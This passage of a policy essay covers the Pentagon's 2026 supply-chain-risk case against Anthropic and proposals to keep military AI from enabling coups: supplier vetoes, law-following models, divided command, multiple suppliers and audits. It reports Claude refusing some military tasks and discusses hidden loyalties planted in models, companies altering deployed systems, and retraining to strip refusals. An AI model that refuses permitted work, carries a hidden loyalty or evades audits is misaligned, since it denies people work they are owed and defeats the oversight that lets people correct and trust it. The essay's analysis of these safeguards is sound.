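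Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She found that the company had no backdoor access to models already deployed in national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its technology only days before he declared it a risk, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

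A federal appeals court in Washington ruled on 25 September, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not its reasons. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use those restrictions to block work the department considered necessary. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could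 in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

Despite Anthropic's victory in California, this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials supported the request, Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds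 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe the dispute differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic would not let its software help with battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition. If Michael is right, the company was refusing ordinary military work, and the Pentagon had a stronger reason to find another supplier, though not necessarily to blacklist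 Anthropic.

### Whether a company should hold a veto

The case for letting suppliers veto uses of armed machines is that automation removes other people who could refuse. Suppliers are unelected, but so are soldiers, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can still protect an elected parliament. Forethought recommends contracts that give both the company and the government the power to veto particularly dangerous deployments.

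Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company that could switch off an army's software in the middle of a war might decide the war, or demand a favour in return for leaving it on. The heads of AI companies are also among the people who might attempt a coup, so giving them control of the weapons would be an odd safeguard against one.

Refusing to sell something is different from keeping control of it after the sale. If a company fixes its limits before delivery and publishes them, the government knows what it is buying and can go elsewhere. A hidden switch or an unannounced update would let the company interfere whenever it liked. NSPM-11 sensibly prohibits such interference. Gokmen (2026), in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*, reports that no company may "disable, degrade, or modify" a system the military depends on without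 prior approval. However, the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Mondaq reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which would penalise open limits as well as hidden ones.

An open veto is also weak when the government has other suppliers. Suppose five companies could provide the software, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of refusing. All five would refuse only about 8 per cent of the time. One company's refusal can delay a project and draw public attention to it, which is useful while Congress has passed no law on the matter, but it can't replace a law that binds every supplier. It is probably best to let companies refuse openly and in advance, without punishment, and to give them no means of controlling weapons they have already delivered.

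### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Forethought proposes training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. If this worked, every robot would act like a soldier who knew the constitution and couldn't be bribed or frightened. This would be the closest replacement for human soldiers' refusal to take part in a coup, and it would constrain company executives as well as presidents.

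Requiring armed machines to follow the law would prevent only what the law forbids. In May 1989 the Chinese government declared martial law before it sent troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a machine that followed Chinese law might have joined them. An American machine would have to accept a valid order under the Insurrection Act. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup may be legal.

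A leader who controlled the software could retrain it or run a copy that had never learned to refuse. To make this harder, Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and keeping it in several safe places. Anyone with access to the model and its fingerprint could check whether the model had changed. This would not stop tampering, and in wartime a leader would have a good excuse for frequent changes.

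In war, the main drawback of software that refuses unlawful orders would be that it also refuses some lawful ones. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the software refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders it would refuse about 101, about 100 of them wrongly. Officers would soon want to turn it off. The Pentagon's complaints about tasks Claude refused suggest that this would happen well before any robot faced a crowd. Designers could reduce the problem by making machines refuse only flagrantly unlawful orders in battle, but apply much stricter rules to force against civilians at home. However, an army defending its own territory, as Ukraine's is, would fight its whole war under the stricter rules.

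### Dividing command among officials

Forethought also recommends that no individual control enough military AI to carry out a coup. Orders could go through several officers, or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to block them. This would prevent a president or general with lawful authority over the robots from simply ordering them to seize power.

Suppose armed robots could operate inside the country only if at least three of five officials agreed, each deciding independently. If each official had a 20 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order, it would go through about 6 per cent of the time. If each had a 90 per cent chance of answering and approving a lawful order in a real emergency, it would go through about 99 per cent of the time. Requiring all five to agree would stop nearly every unlawful order, but also about 41 per cent of the lawful ones.

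A president who could appoint all five officials might choose people who each had an 80 per cent chance of approving whatever he asked. The unlawful order would then go through about 94 per cent of the time. The number of officials therefore matters less than whether different institutions choose them. A leader could also declare an emergency and suspend the rule, or build a separate robot guard that the rule didn't cover.

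Approval by committee is far too slow for shooting down a missile, so it would make sense only for larger decisions, such as moving robots into a city. Even then, an enemy might kill or cut off the officials who must approve. The United States uses only a limited version of shared approval for nuclear weapons. No crew member can launch a missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

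### Several suppliers and outside audits

Buying AI from several independent companies is meant to prevent any one of them from putting a secret loyalty into the whole army. AI systems from different companies could also monitor one another. But if five companies each supplied an equal share of the force, each share would be 20 per cent, twice what Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Using several suppliers also would not protect against a president whom all the machines obey.

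A leader could get rid of an unwelcome supplier by cancelling its contract or declaring it a security risk. The Anthropic case shows how quickly this can happen, even though a court later found part of the government's action illegal. If only companies that accept every lawful use remain, the army may have several suppliers but none that would object. In wartime, using several systems also requires more spare parts and training, and makes it harder to get machines to work together. If one company's AI were clearly the best, using another's could lead to more deaths.

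Independent audits would look for hidden loyalties and for ways around a model's restrictions. Forethought wants auditors to inspect the model's internals, training data and training code, because hiding a loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that methods for understanding the inner workings of AI models are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept.

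Audits take time, and every important update needs a new one, but an army at war may want to change its drone software as soon as the enemy finds a new way to jam the drones. A leader could also obstruct audits by classifying the model, refusing the auditors security clearance, or dismissing them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. These officials investigate misconduct inside government departments. Auditors who reported to Congress and the courts as well as the president would be harder to remove.

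Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that they would still help, because removing some would require other people's consent, and because a leader who never sees an easy opportunity for a coup may never seriously consider one. It also argues that even powerful people should want safeguards now, while none of them knows who would end up in control. A president with two years left in office will find this more persuasive than one who expects to stay.

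### Why rivals hurry

All these safeguards slow an army down, and armies compare themselves with their enemies. The Pentagon's April doctrine says American forces may need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI". On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. He argued that the military's procedures were not keeping up with changes in warfare (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

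Two governments may both rush to deploy armed robots even if each would prefer that both wait. Suppose a government gains 10 units by deploying first while its rival waits, and loses 10 by waiting while its rival deploys. Suppose also that rushing leads to failures that lose it 4 units. If the rival waits, the government gains 6 by rushing and nothing by waiting, and if the rival rushes, it loses 4 by rushing and 10 by waiting. Each government therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and lose 4, when they would have lost nothing if both had waited.

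If the harm from failures were 12 instead of 4, waiting would be better whatever the rival did. So governments might slow down on their own if robots deployed in haste often shot their own side. But a government counts mainly the failures that hurt it. Officials thinking about next year's war may leave out the risk that a later leader will turn the robots on the public. A leader who wants more power might even count that as a benefit.

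A treaty could let both sides wait if each could check that the other was complying. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a treaty on medium-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons from Soviet warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can similarly tell an autonomous drone from a remotely controlled one, because a software change can turn one into the other. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control, and suggest that countries could begin by telling one another more about their military AI.

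Rivalry can also undo existing agreements. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. All five are democracies with good reason to be afraid, and most had followed the ban for more than a decade.

The history of nuclear weapons is a little more encouraging. After 1946 a civilian agency had custody of American atomic bombs. As the Soviet threat grew, presidents transferred more and more of them to the military, and by the late 1960s the agency had lost custody altogether. But the coded locks introduced in the 1960s survived, probably because they hardly delay a commander who has the right code. This suggests that engineers should make safeguards fast, since slow ones are unlikely to last through a long military rivalry.

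### How to find out whether the rules would hold

The new version of Directive 3000.09 will be an early sign of whether rivalry is forcing the Pentagon to give up its own checks. If the Pentagon keeps both reviews and narrows the waiver, that has not happened yet. If it drops the reviews in peacetime, stricter rules seem unlikely to survive a war. A rule on using autonomous weapons inside the United States would be even more important than these provisions. Published counts of waivers, at Homeland Security as well as the Pentagon, would show how often officials use the exceptions they already have.

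Independent testers could mix unlawful orders, some with a convincing legal opinion attached, into realistic exercises. They could then count how many of these the machines carried out and how many lawful orders they wrongly refused. Generals would have much less reason to object to machines that can refuse orders if wrongful refusals were rare even under time pressure. But law-following AI would offer little protection against a leader who controlled the software if a few days of retraining removed the refusals without any outside auditor noticing.

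The best evidence on whether countries can choose how to command their armed robots would come from countries that face similar enemies but adopt different rules. If some divide control of their robots and keep it divided through a war without fighting noticeably worse, then competition does not force a country to put its robots under one person. If they all abandon divided control within a few months of the first serious attack, countries would have to rely on protections that a government can't remove quickly, such as keeping enough human soldiers.
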